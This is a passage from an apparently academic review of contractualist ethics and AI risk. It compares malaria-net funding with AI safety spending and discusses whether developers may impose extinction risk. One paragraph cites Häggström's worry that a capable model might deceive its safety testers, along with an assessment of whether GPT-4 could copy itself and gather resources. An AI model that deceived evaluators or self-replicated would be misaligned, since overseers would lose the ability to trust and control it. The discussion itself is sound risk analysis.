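Combining small risks causes trouble for Curran's approach as well. Heikkinen (2022) notes in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* that Joe Horton has raised severe problems for limited aggregation in cases involving risk or repeated choices. Suppose a doctor can either cure a stranger's migraine or remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from a patient called Bea. It seems reasonable to cure the migraine. But suppose he faces the same choice five million times, with a new stranger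 and a new risk to Bea each time. If he always cures the migraine, there is a more than 99% chance that he will have let one person die to cure millions of migraines, which limited aggregation was supposed to forbid.

We could judge all the doctor's choices together, but then whether he may cure one migraine depends on which other choices we group with it. The same problem arises for Arthur. His donation alone has a one-in-two-million chance of saving anyone, but a large research programme that includes it might have a much better chance. Horton favours always adding up people's claims. This avoids the problem, but it also means that enough late passengers could justify letting the train run over the man.

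### One known victim or a thousand unknown ones

The ex ante view faces an objection even in cases that don't involve AI or the far future. Suppose two missiles are in flight and a defence crew can shoot down only one. If not stopped, the first will kill a farmer who is alone in his field. The second will kill 1,000 of the billion people who live in large cities, but nobody can tell which 1,000.

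Each city dweller has a one-in-a-million chance of being among the victims, while the farmer is certain to die. His ex ante complaint is a million times as strong as any of theirs, so on the ex ante view the crew should save him. Limited aggregation doesn't change this if a one-in-a-million risk fails the Sacrifice Test. The crew would knowingly let 1,000 people die to save one, only because they don't know who the 1,000 are. Many people would see this as a good reason to reject the ex ante view.

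Rüger makes a similar point by varying the selective vaccine case. Doctors have tested all the children and found that exactly 1,000 carry the genotype, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of which ones they are. For all anybody knows, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, as with the unreliable vaccine. Frick would have to permit the selective vaccine here but forbid it if the records had survived, even though the vaccine is the same and the same children would die in both cases.

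In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of thicker glass. The thicker glass would deflect the bullets but crack, and the debris would permanently disfigure the 25 hostages inside, reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would save her. In a second version, the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante contractualist would have you let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

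This choice also gives the highest total well-being. When every hostage is equally likely to be in any of the boxes, one hostage's prospects are the average of what happens in all 26. Rüger concludes that ex ante contractualism implicitly relies on adding up benefits and harms across people, which contractualists are supposed to reject.

An ex ante contractualist might reply that the children's genotypes are already settled, even if we don't know them, whereas with the unreliable vaccine it isn't yet settled who will die. But Frick can't easily say this, because he treats all these probabilities as measures of what we know. Rüger also doubts that chances exist independently of our knowledge.

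Ex post theorists avoid the problem with the missiles. Whichever 1,000 city dwellers die, each will have as strong a complaint as the farmer, so the crew may save the larger group. Suppose instead that the second missile has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding and killing all billion city dwellers, and otherwise harms no one. The expected number of deaths is still 1,000. On Curran's way of discounting, the crew should now save the farmer even on the ex post view. That seems less absurd, because they will almost certainly save a life without anyone else being harmed. An AI catastrophe is more like this second version, so an objection that is powerful against the ex ante view doesn't refute her ex post argument.

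Frick himself doesn't think that one known victim matters more than any number of unknown ones. As Heikkinen explains, he holds a pluralist view on which the strongest individual claim is only part of what makes an act right or wrong. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, considers cases in which helping those most at risk conflicts with saving the greater number. He thinks ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many of them but may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

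A pluralist can say that the crew should save the 1,000, but this weakens his objection to AI research. If expected lives count for something, Arthur might still be right to treat the ten patients when the research would save 50 people in expectation, but it is much less clear that he should when it would save a billion. Heikkinen sees this and stipulates that the research in his example is better in expectation, but not overwhelmingly so. Longtermists such as Greaves and MacAskill would say that such research usually is overwhelmingly better.

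### Heikkinen and Moreno on future people

In Heikkinen's example, Sarah can give $1 million either to GiveDirectly, which hands out cash to extremely poor families in Uganda, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI. The cash would definitely help about a thousand households, whereas the research has a very small chance of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible theories that restrict aggregation would favour the cash. He relies on Frick's argument for judging claims ex ante, so the missiles are a bigger problem for him than for Curran, who also argues from the ex post view.

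Heikkinen also describes a conflict that doesn't depend on risk. In his example, Lisa can spend $1 million on saving one person's life now, or on a foundation that will treat the minor ailments of at least a million people over hundreds of years. A longtermist would set up the foundation, but anyone who restricts aggregation would save the life. Heikkinen suggests that humanity's survival may be like the foundation. Even if existing benefits the people who will be born, it may benefit each of them less than escaping extreme poverty benefits someone alive today.

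Greaves and MacAskill argue against views of this kind by pointing out that a person in wartime Britain may be obliged to join the fight, or a citizen to vote, even though doing so gives any particular other person only a tiny expected benefit. Heikkinen replies that supporters of limited aggregation don't have to ignore tiny benefits. They can say you ought to vote, provided you don't have to leave someone to die to get to the polling station.

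Greaves and MacAskill also argue that ordinary moral limits give way when enough is at stake. For example, it would be right to lie to a murderer to save ten people. But Heikkinen points out that each of those ten has a far stronger claim than the murderer does. The principle looks much less plausible when applied to letting someone die so that nobody in the history of the universe ever breaks a nail, because no individual has a strong complaint about a broken nail, even if the total at stake is enormous.

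Moreno starts from a stricter view, which goes back to the philosopher John Taurek. Taurek argues that if five people die instead of one, that is worse for each of the five and better for the one, but nobody experiences five deaths. In the version Moreno adopts, people with equal claims should get equal chances of rescue, and someone with a much stronger claim may take priority.

At first, this view supports longtermism. Most people who will ever live haven't been born yet, so the person with the worst life and the person we could benefit most are both probably in the future. Their claims might be stronger than anybody's now. Moreno argues that this changes once we consider how unlikely we are to succeed in helping them. If AI research had a separate chance of helping each future generation, having many generations would make it likely that we helped somebody. But it would help either all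 of them or none, so their number doesn't improve the odds. She favours the near to medium term, but thinks someone with her view could still support work on extinction risks if it had a high enough chance of success.

### Which belief to give up

Curran doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. Someone who is confident that we shouldn't add up small claims might conclude that we have little duty to help people in the far future. Those people's complaints would be weak because we can do so little to change their prospects, not because they matter less than we do. She argues that this would be true even if the existing risk were high, though she allows that people who are likely to be very badly off might deserve extra priority. She also accepts that some ways of helping the future, such as leaving money in a trust, are reliable enough to escape her argument.

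One could instead treat the case as evidence against limiting aggregation. The argument that Arthur should treat the ten patients also seems to count against many precautions governments now take. A city council might have to choose between strengthening a dam that will almost certainly hold anyway and paying for a few patients' treatment. If the council must always choose the patients, it may never be allowed to protect the many more people who live below the dam. Curran acknowledges this could show that theories restricting aggregation are unworkable in practice.

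Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against these theories instead of trying to accommodate them. Nearly every project longtermists propose offers future people either a small benefit or a small chance of a large one. If longtermists supported only projects that satisfied limits on aggregation, they would have to give up much of their work on preventing extinction, which is too central to their position to abandon.

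Curran still thinks that a plausible moral theory shouldn't require us to let the man on the railway line die, and that it should at least permit us to work on preventing catastrophes. But she suspects that no theory can consistently meet both conditions.

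## How large must the AI risk be before contractualism favours reducing it?

Curran's philanthropist, Arthur, has an easy choice if he refuses to add up small claims, because his AI research would barely change any citizen's risk of death. Real choices are less lopsided, since many AI researchers think the risk from AI is thousands of times higher than the one in a million that Arthur's citizens face, and most people who sleep under a donated malaria net would have survived without it.

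### The argument for malaria nets

In *If contractualism, then AMF* (2023), published by the research group Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author argue that contractualists should fund malaria nets before work to prevent human extinction. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies the nets.

The argument begins with harms that are certain to happen unless we step in. Under contractualism, we should free Jones from the transmitter room however many viewers miss the match as a result. Rescuing Jones causes the viewers' disappointment, so preventing a few grave harms should be even easier to justify when we only fail to prevent many tiny ones.

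They then extend the point to risks, judging claims ex ante. Suppose Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the next hour, and 200 other people each have a 0.01 chance. You can remove Amy's risk or the risk to the 200, but not both. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation, and helping Amy saves half a life. But Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's, so under ex ante contractualism you should probably help her.

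Fischer and his co-author think that people who need nets are in a similar position to Amy. A donation to AMF reduces some people's risk of dying from malaria, while work on extinction reduces everybody's risk of death by much less. They think counting future people doesn't help the case for extinction work, because we have to discount a future person's claim by the chance that she will ever exist, and any particular egg and sperm are extremely unlikely to meet. Finneron-Burns would presumably reject this discount, since she assesses principles from standpoints that somebody or other will occupy. Fischer and his co-author say that contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality, and that most people don't care about justifying themselves to whoever lives in the far future.

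*If Contractualism, Then AMF* allows numbers to count in some cases. If you can save Nora from death or one other person from paraplegia, you should save Nora. But if two people face paraplegia, saving Nora outright would treat the second as though he weren't there, so perhaps you should hold a lottery weighted in her favour. If enough people face paraplegia, you should save them instead. One commenter in the paper's online discussion objects that saving Nora wouldn't ignore the second person. The commenter says we would have considered his claim and found it weaker than hers, which is how contractualism is supposed to work.

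Fischer and his co-author concede that if extinction from AI is likely enough, and we can make enough difference to it, AI work "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism". But the danger has to threaten people who are already alive, and they note that people commonly assume such work might cut the risk by only one in 10,000. In 2023 they also noted that estimates of the risk varied enormously and that many were very low. The median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey estimated the risk at 10%, but the question had no end date, so some of that risk may fall on people who aren't born yet.

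### What $1 billion does for each person

Suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000. The same sum spent on nets covers 330 million people and averts one death per $5,000. The AI spending saves 800,000 lives in expectation and the nets save 200,000. But the nets cut each covered person's risk of death by about six in 10,000, six times as much as the AI spending does. As in Amy's case, the option that helps the people with the strongest claims saves a quarter as many lives in expectation as the other.

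*Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a $276 million grant to AMF for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, which is about $4,100 per death averted, or 243,000 deaths averted for $1 billion. Each net in use protects about 1.8 people, according to GiveWell's *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021), so 92 million nets would cover 166 million people and cut each person's risk of dying by about four in 10,000.

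But GiveWell thinks all but 46 million of the nets would have been distributed anyway. If we knew who would have gone without a net, we could say that about 83 million people each gain eight in 10,000 and the rest gain nothing. If we don't know, everyone's expected gain is still four in 10,000, because each person might have received a net anyway.

Young children gain the most from malaria nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* attributes about 70% of malaria deaths worldwide to African children under five. If these children account for the same share of the deaths that nets avert, and a sixth of the people covered, the Congo grant cuts each child's risk by 17 to 34 in 10,000. The last two columns of the table show how much AI spending would cut everyone's risk by the same amount, assuming that every $1 billion achieves as much as the first.

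| Figures for nets | Cut per person covered | Cut per child under five | AI spending to match the cut per person | AI spending to match the cut per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated | 6 in 10,000 | 25 in 10,000 | $6 billion | $25 billion |
| GiveWell, all nets | 4 in 10,000 | 17 in 10,000 | $4 billion | $17 billion |
| GiveWell, additional nets only | 8 in 10,000 | 34 in 10,000 | $8 billion | $34 billion |

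The evidence for malaria nets is much stronger than the evidence for reducing AI risk. GiveWell has studied how well nets prevent malaria in the Congo, how many children die of it and how long the nets last, though it still has unanswered questions that could change its estimates (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2025). Nobody has comparable evidence that $1 billion would cut AI risk by one in 10,000.

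How large the AI risk must be depends on what share of it the money removes. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If they are right, then on the stipulated figures the AI spending benefits each person as much as a net does when the risk is 6%, and as much as a net benefits a young child when the risk is 25%. Someone who added up benefits across people would switch to the AI spending at a risk of only 0.25%. The contractualist's threshold of 6% is 24 times as high because AI threatens 24 times as many people as the nets cover, and she gives no weight to the number of people.

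A contractualist who accepts limited aggregation might favour reducing AI risk when the risk is smaller. It seems you may refuse a one in 10,000 chance of death, even if accepting it would spare a stranger a six in 10,000 chance of death. If so, the small claims pass Curran's Sacrifice Test and we can add them up, which favours the AI spending because it saves more lives in expectation. It is less clear that the small claims pass when the competing claim belongs to a child whose chance of survival would rise by 34 in 10,000.

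One could also object that contractualism doesn't favour nets. A commenter on *If Contractualism, Then AMF* imagines Mary, who will almost certainly die from a rare disease unless somebody spends $1 billion to cure her. Her claim is more than a thousand times as strong as that of a typical person who needs a net, so it seems that we should cure her, even though spending the money on nets would save 200,000 people. Fischer says people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small ones. That seems right, but a natural explanation is that the same money could help many others, and contractualists aren't supposed to add those people's claims together.

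### How much does the existing risk matter?

Curran argues that the claims of Arthur's citizens are weak mainly because Arthur can reduce each citizen's risk by so little. This is her reply to critics who might object that her example is unfair because the citizens face such a tiny risk to begin with. If one donation cuts a person's risk from 50% to 49.99% and another removes a 0.01% risk from somebody else, each person's risk falls by one in 10,000. Their claims are therefore equally strong unless we give extra weight to people who are badly off.

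This is compatible with Fischer and his co-author's concession, but the existing risk still matters indirectly because it limits how much anyone can gain. If the risk to living people is below six in 10,000, no amount of AI spending can benefit them as much as the nets benefit the people they cover. A higher risk may also make the work more effective. If research removes 1% of whatever risk there is, doubling the risk doubles each person's gain.

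That second connection may fail in practice. Michael, a commenter on *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, observes that people who put the risk from AI above 85% tend to be pessimistic about how much we can reduce it. He also considers people with weak immune systems in places where malaria is common. If 30% of them would catch malaria in a year and half of those would die, protecting them could cut their risk of death by as much as 15 percentage points. To match that, AI work would have to eliminate nearly all of a very large risk, or a big share of an even larger one. Fischer thinks these are the right numbers to argue about, but he doubts that we can reduce AI risk much and worries that some attempts would increase it.

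Curran argues that we make so little difference because we can't reliably control the far future. This applies less clearly to a catastrophe that might happen within twenty years. Researchers can test some safety methods on existing systems, and governments can change what companies are allowed to build, though these efforts may still fail to reduce the risk.

Curran's exception for people who are likely to be badly off could help future generations who face a high risk, but among living people it seems to strengthen the case for nets. A high AI risk would worsen everyone's prospects, but children in the Congo would face that same risk as well as a nearly 5% chance of an early death involving malaria. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that 8.4% of these children die before their fifth birthday and that malaria contributes to about 56% of the deaths.

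The strength of a claim also depends on what a person might suffer. Fischer and his co-author allow that one person could have a stronger claim to avoid a 0.01% chance of fifty years of torture than another has to avoid a 10% chance of death. Preventing possible torture by AI systems could therefore take priority over providing malaria nets. They reply that such torture is extremely unlikely, and that it would be hard to justify letting a child catch malaria to make it slightly less likely.

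Michael raises the opposite possibility, that AI could help people live for thousands of years. Each person killed in a catastrophe would then lose far more years than we ordinarily assume. But a child who dies of malaria would lose those extra years too, so both deaths would be worse. The possibility of longer lives is also an objection to pausing AI development, because some people might die waiting for treatments that could have saved them.

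### Gifts, donors and policies

A donor can give somebody the full benefit of a net for far less than $1 billion. On the stipulated figures, $5,000 covers 1,650 people and cuts each one's risk by the same six in 10,000. AI safety spending helps everyone at once, and each person's gain grows with the budget, so a $5,000 gift would cut each person's risk by one in two billion. For someone who would lose fifty years of life in a catastrophe, that is an expected gain of less than a second. The gift would still save four lives in expectation, compared with one for the nets, but the people who need nets have claims 1.2 million times as strong.

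At $6 billion, the AI spending would cut everyone's risk by six in 10,000, matching the protection from nets. Above that, it would protect most people who need nets better than the nets would, so they couldn't object to it on their own behalf. Young children could still object until the budget reached $25 billion. These figures unrealistically assume that returns never diminish. According to Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight*, AMF's funding shortfall for 2026 is about $200 million, so it would struggle to spend billions more as effectively. AI safety groups might also run out of good projects or qualified staff.

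The size of the budget matters so much that we need to know what counts as a single choice. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and awards it in grants of $100,000. If it assesses each grant alone, it will choose nets every time, because $100,000 can barely reduce any one person's risk from AI. If it assesses all 100,000 grants together, it will find that AI work could cut everyone's risk by one in 1,000, which is more than nets do for the average recipient. Michael similarly compares spending $100,000 with spending $100 million a year.

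The same problem can arise without any money. Suppose you are certain to help Ann, but you could instead investigate whether to help Ben or Cat, which would leave each of the three with a one-third chance. Ann's chance would fall by 67 percentage points, while Ben's and Cat's would each rise by only 33, so Ann has the strongest complaint. But you could consider Ben first and give him and Ann a 50% chance each, since his gain would match her loss. You could then include Cat, whose chance would rise by 33 points while Ann's and Ben's fell by 17 each. These two steps give all three the one-third chance that you weren't allowed to choose directly.

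Assessing each donor's lifetime giving avoids the problem with the foundation's grants, but it makes little difference for most donors. Someone who gave $5,000 a year for forty years would contribute $200,000, which would cut each person's risk by one in 50 million if spent on AI. That is still far less than a net does. A billionaire might reach a different answer. That seems reasonable if she can achieve something that smaller donors can't, but odd if thousands of people with the same total could achieve it together.

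Contractualists have a reason to consider what all those people could do together, because Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than isolated acts. If two million people each gave $5,000, they would raise $10 billion. Most of the people they might help could prefer a principle that directed the money to AI safety. But if only one donor follows this principle, she gives up the chance to protect 1,650 people from malaria, and everyone else gets less than a second of extra life. Those 1,650 people could reasonably reject a principle that required this.

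A better principle might ask her to join a large AI safety effort only if enough others will contribute for it to succeed. A donor acting alone would then buy nets, but someone who could help organise a multibillion-dollar fund might have to choose AI safety. This answer depends on judging what the group does together, because her own gift would make only a small difference even in a large fund.

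A state can overcome part of this problem by collecting taxes. If the United States taxed every resident about $3, it would raise $1 billion, which on the stipulated figures would cut each resident's risk by one in 10,000. Most people would probably accept that bargain for their own sake, even without a cost-benefit analysis that adds up small gains. But the state would still have to consider what else it could do with the money. The AI spending would be harder to justify if the money came from a malaria budget than if it came from what people would have spent on themselves.

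These comparisons are about whom to help. People may have much stronger complaints against a company that puts them in danger than against a donor who fails to protect them.

### Dangers that everyone shares

A commenter called Eli objects, in the discussion of *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, that a society of contractualists might neglect every large problem that no one person can do much about, such as climate change or war between great powers. If each scientist could help an identifiable person more by earning money for AMF, nobody would be left to work on climate change.

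Fischer replies that we have to compare the alternatives. He finds it plausible that we don't owe it to anyone to work on climate change if we could help starving children instead. Eli thinks this is a bizarre conclusion for a moral theory. Another commenter points out that AMF would run out of uses for the money if enough people followed this advice. Some people could then work on other problems, though they might have to spend enormous sums on people like Mary. Contractualism allows work on shared dangers when the alternative is buying luxuries, but somebody will usually have a stronger claim.

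Curran describes a harder case for contractualists in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either remove the danger with an expensive engineering project or treat one patient, Donald, who will otherwise die. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but it cuts each resident's risk by only 0.05 percentage points, so Donald has the strongest claim. Curran agrees that governments seem obliged to protect the city and that contractualists would find it hard to accept the opposite conclusion.

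Her first solution is to assess a whole programme of disaster prevention from the ex post view. She compares a single project to one ticket in a 1,000-ticket lottery, where the winning ticket would save 100,000 people. Buying one ticket will almost certainly save nobody, so an ex post contractualist would rather use the money to save one life. But buying one ticket in each of 3,000 such lotteries would give a 95% chance of winning at least once. The people this could be expected to save would then have complaints almost as strong as those of people who could be saved for certain.

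Curran thinks this won't work for catastrophic risks, because each project makes so little difference that we would need an impractically large number of them. If all the projects are meant to prevent the same catastrophe, their combined chance of preventing it also can't be higher than the chance that it would otherwise happen. If the risk from AI is 10%, even a perfect programme has a 90% chance of saving nobody. An ex post contractualist who wants to be almost certain of saving lives would therefore favour the programme only if the AI risk were extremely high.

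This requirement is also too strict for many ordinary programmes. Curran considers disaster prevention with a 70% chance of saving lives, which we surely shouldn't rule out. She suggests that contractualists could permit it by accepting limited aggregation, so that many complaints discounted by 30% could together outweigh a few complaints against certain death. Limited aggregation might also permit a very successful AI programme. You are allowed to refuse to run a 10% risk of death to save a stranger, so complaints against a 10% risk seem to pass the Sacrifice Test. If a programme could remove the whole risk, we could add up those complaints and they would easily outweigh Donald's.

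Assessing whole programmes can also justify projects that do no good. A government could add a worthless AI project to an effective flood-defence programme, and the package would still probably save lives. Curran recognises this. One could require every project to contribute something, but the volcano project contributes very little on its own, which is why she assessed the whole programme.

Her other solution depends on why a project is unlikely to save lives. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably protect people when an earthquake happens, so the longer the period we consider, the more confident we can be that they will save somebody. Attempts to influence the far future don't become more reliable in this way. Some AI safety measures, such as a thoroughly tested method of shutting down dangerous systems, might resemble earthquake-resistant buildings. But if the main danger comes during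 a single transition to more powerful AI, considering a longer period won't add more occasions for the method to save people.

### What contractualism can still recommend

Curran thinks ex ante contractualists who want to help future people should look for ways to benefit them with high confidence. Besides leaving money in a trust, they could fund research, public health or education to try to speed up progress. If this brought forward improvements in living standards by five years, many people might benefit, but each would probably gain only a little. Their claims could therefore still be weaker than those of people who need help now.

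Ex post contractualists can support a wider range of projects, as long as each one makes a substantial difference to the probability of a serious harm. This condition protects them from Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit in return for your wallet. Someone who always maximised expected value might have to pay, even if the stranger was almost certainly lying. An ex post contractualist could refuse because paying would barely change anyone's chance of receiving the benefit.

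A contractualist would also save someone like Donald rather than remove a 0.1% risk from AI, because even complete success would make only a small difference to each person's risk. If the risk were 30% and a treaty could cut it to 10%, everyone would have a claim to the treaty based on a 20-point reduction in their risk. Together, these claims might outweigh Donald's if she accepted limited aggregation, but none would outweigh his if she compared people one at a time.

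## May developers impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it?

Philosophers call it risk imposition when someone's actions expose other people to a chance of harm, for example when a company builds dangerous AI. Most people think imposing a risk needs more justification than failing to help, but it is hard to explain which risks are acceptable and why.

### Driving and Russian roulette

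Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. If people had a right only against harm, he would not have wronged her, but a right against every risk of harm would make it wrong to drive.

A rule that permitted any risk of death below a cutoff, such as one in 10,000, would let someone impose a small risk again and again until the victim was almost certain to die. It would also ignore people's reasons for imposing risks. An ambulance driver may speed through a town to save a patient, but firing a revolver with a million chambers at a stranger for fun seems wrong, even if the ambulance is more likely to kill somebody.

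In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered one solution to this puzzle, which is to let people take risks provided they compensate anyone they harm. But people would still live in fear of serious injury, and some risk-takers couldn't afford to pay. Nozick accepted that a society may prohibit some risky activities, though it may owe compensation to the people it restricts. We owe nothing to a man we stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. But if we ban a man with epilepsy from driving, we deprive him of an ordinary and important part of life, so we should compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis.

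If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), David McCarthy argues that people have a right against the risk itself. Others may infringe this right if they have a good enough reason, but they can owe compensation even when no harm results. On this view, developers might owe compensation before any catastrophe. A careful driver imposes so little risk that they would owe each pedestrian almost nothing. But if people would want at least $10,000 each to accept an extra 1% risk of death, a developer who imposed that risk on 8 billion people would owe them at least $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

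In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that a risk that comes to nothing is still bad because it reduces the options a person can safely choose. If somebody buries landmines in a field you like to cross, you have lost a safe walk even if you never step on one. It is less clear what option the sleeping stranger lost in the moment before the trigger clicked. But the idea fits AI well, because nobody can move out of range of an AI catastrophe as people often can with a dangerous factory.

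Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all gain from having roads, and even people who don't drive need ambulances and food deliveries. Frontier AI is much less reciprocal. A farmer in Niger who has never used a chatbot imposes no comparable risk on engineers in San Francisco. The engineers face the same danger from AI as she does, but they also receive salaries and shares. Developers can reply that new medicines would eventually reach her too, so whether the exchange is fair depends partly on how likely that is.

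In *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), James Lenman argues, roughly, that I may expose you to a risk if I act on principles that aim to keep everyone safe and take precautions to match. A careful driver who hits a child can honestly tell her parents that he was driving in a way meant to avoid hurting anyone. A man who plays Russian roulette with someone else's life can't say this, however many chambers his revolver has.

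AI developers could claim to pass Lenman's test because they check models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that these checks are inadequate because testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might deceive them. They also have to run the model inside the company before they know whether doing so is safe. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, called for more research on the danger, and released the model anyway.

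Häggström compares this with the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it was very unlikely to, but that further work was highly desirable. The people in charge went ahead with the test. People took precautions in both cases, so neither is much like Russian roulette. But Lenman's test requires the precautions to match the danger. A developer who thought a model had a one in ten chance of killing everyone could hardly claim to be following a plan to keep everyone safe.

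### The taxi and the rising bridge

Häggström's main example is a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. If you have 40 years left to live, the risk would shorten your expected life by almost five months. Häggström assumes you would refuse.

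Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has even more reason for restraint, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, 8 billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers.

The larger stakes don't clearly support Häggström's conclusion, because the possible benefits are also much larger. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. She might accept a 1% risk of a crash, though the other passengers would gain nothing from the jump. People who expect AI to cure fatal diseases think we are all in her position, but even then the driver ought to ask the passengers before jumping.

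It is hard to see how an AI company could ask everyone for consent. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. If each of 8 billion people could veto a project, nobody could build anything that affects many people, including most of the technology that has made the world richer. But Hansson, whom Häggström cites, points out that calling a procedure informed consent is misleading if individuals can't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit projects on this scale.

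Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition held. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that developers need the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority vote doesn't justify a risk in the way a patient's consent does, because it also exposes people who haven't agreed. If most of the passengers on a bus vote to jump the bridge, the woman who voted against it still has a complaint, because the driver could wait. Governments do build dams and airports over some residents' objections, and most people accept this if the procedure is fair and the burdens are limited. But a council that voted to give every resident a 1% chance of death would probably exceed its authority. Democratic consent therefore seems necessary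 for imposing a serious risk of extinction, but it may not be sufficient.

### The Faust parameter

No project is free of risk. Häggström observes that crossing the street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He wouldn't object to the release of GPT-5 if it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He thinks that should carry serious weight, though he doesn't treat it as decisive. He won't name the highest risk he would accept, but he puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, which many people would dispute. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small.

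The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the post *Should GPT exist?* in 2023, while working with OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development.

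Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude or Gemini. If each release has a 2% chance of killing everyone, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten releases and 49% for 35. Four companies that each released three models a year would reach 35 releases in three years. Keeping the total risk over those 35 releases to 2% would require limiting the risk of each to about one in 1,700.

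The true risk may not accumulate so steadily. A new model is often only slightly more capable than the last, so if the last one caused no disaster, the next is probably fairly safe. But a model that can do most AI research by itself might be far more dangerous than anything before it. Aaronson's 2% was also a single risk taken for an enormous benefit, such as learning the origin of the universe, and few model releases will offer that much.

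It is also unclear whose risk limit should count, since Faust staked only his own soul but an AI release could endanger everyone. If a release carries a 1% risk, Aaronson might be content, while a neighbour whose limit is 0.1% has to bear ten times the risk she would accept. Using the lowest limit anyone gives would in effect give everyone a veto. Using the median would expose up to half of humanity to more risk than they would accept.

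Aaronson doubts that developers need permission. He asks who gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, electricity or cars, which all caused great upheaval. He also asks what right anyone has to take AI away now from people who want it. But early printers had no reason to think their presses might kill everyone. And refusing to let a company build a more dangerous model doesn't take away the models people already use.

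### Is the gamble in each person's interest?

Developers might be able to justify the risk without adding up benefits across people. If building AI improves every person's prospects, nobody has an ex ante complaint against it. Suppose you have *L* years left to live without AI and *L′* years if it goes well, and *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. Building it changes your life expectancy from *L* to (1 − *p*)*L′*, which is an increase if *p* is below 1 − *L*/*L′*.

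In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

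| Years left without AI | Years left if AI goes well | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 67% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,400 | 99% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 60 | 1,400 | 96% |

The figures near 100% depend on valuing the thousandth extra year of life as much as the first. Bostrom grants that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. When he allows for this, he recommends somewhat longer delays, but his general conclusions stay the same. He also considers only people alive today, leaving out whatever we might owe to later generations.

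The table compares building AI now with never building it. A patient can often wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom's later models allow for this. If *p*₀ is the risk from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

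or zero if this is negative. For someone with 40 years left, a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year justifies waiting about eight months. A 50% risk justifies waiting about nine years. Bostrom doesn't think his calculations settle what governments should do, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire. His tentative advice is to develop the capability quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

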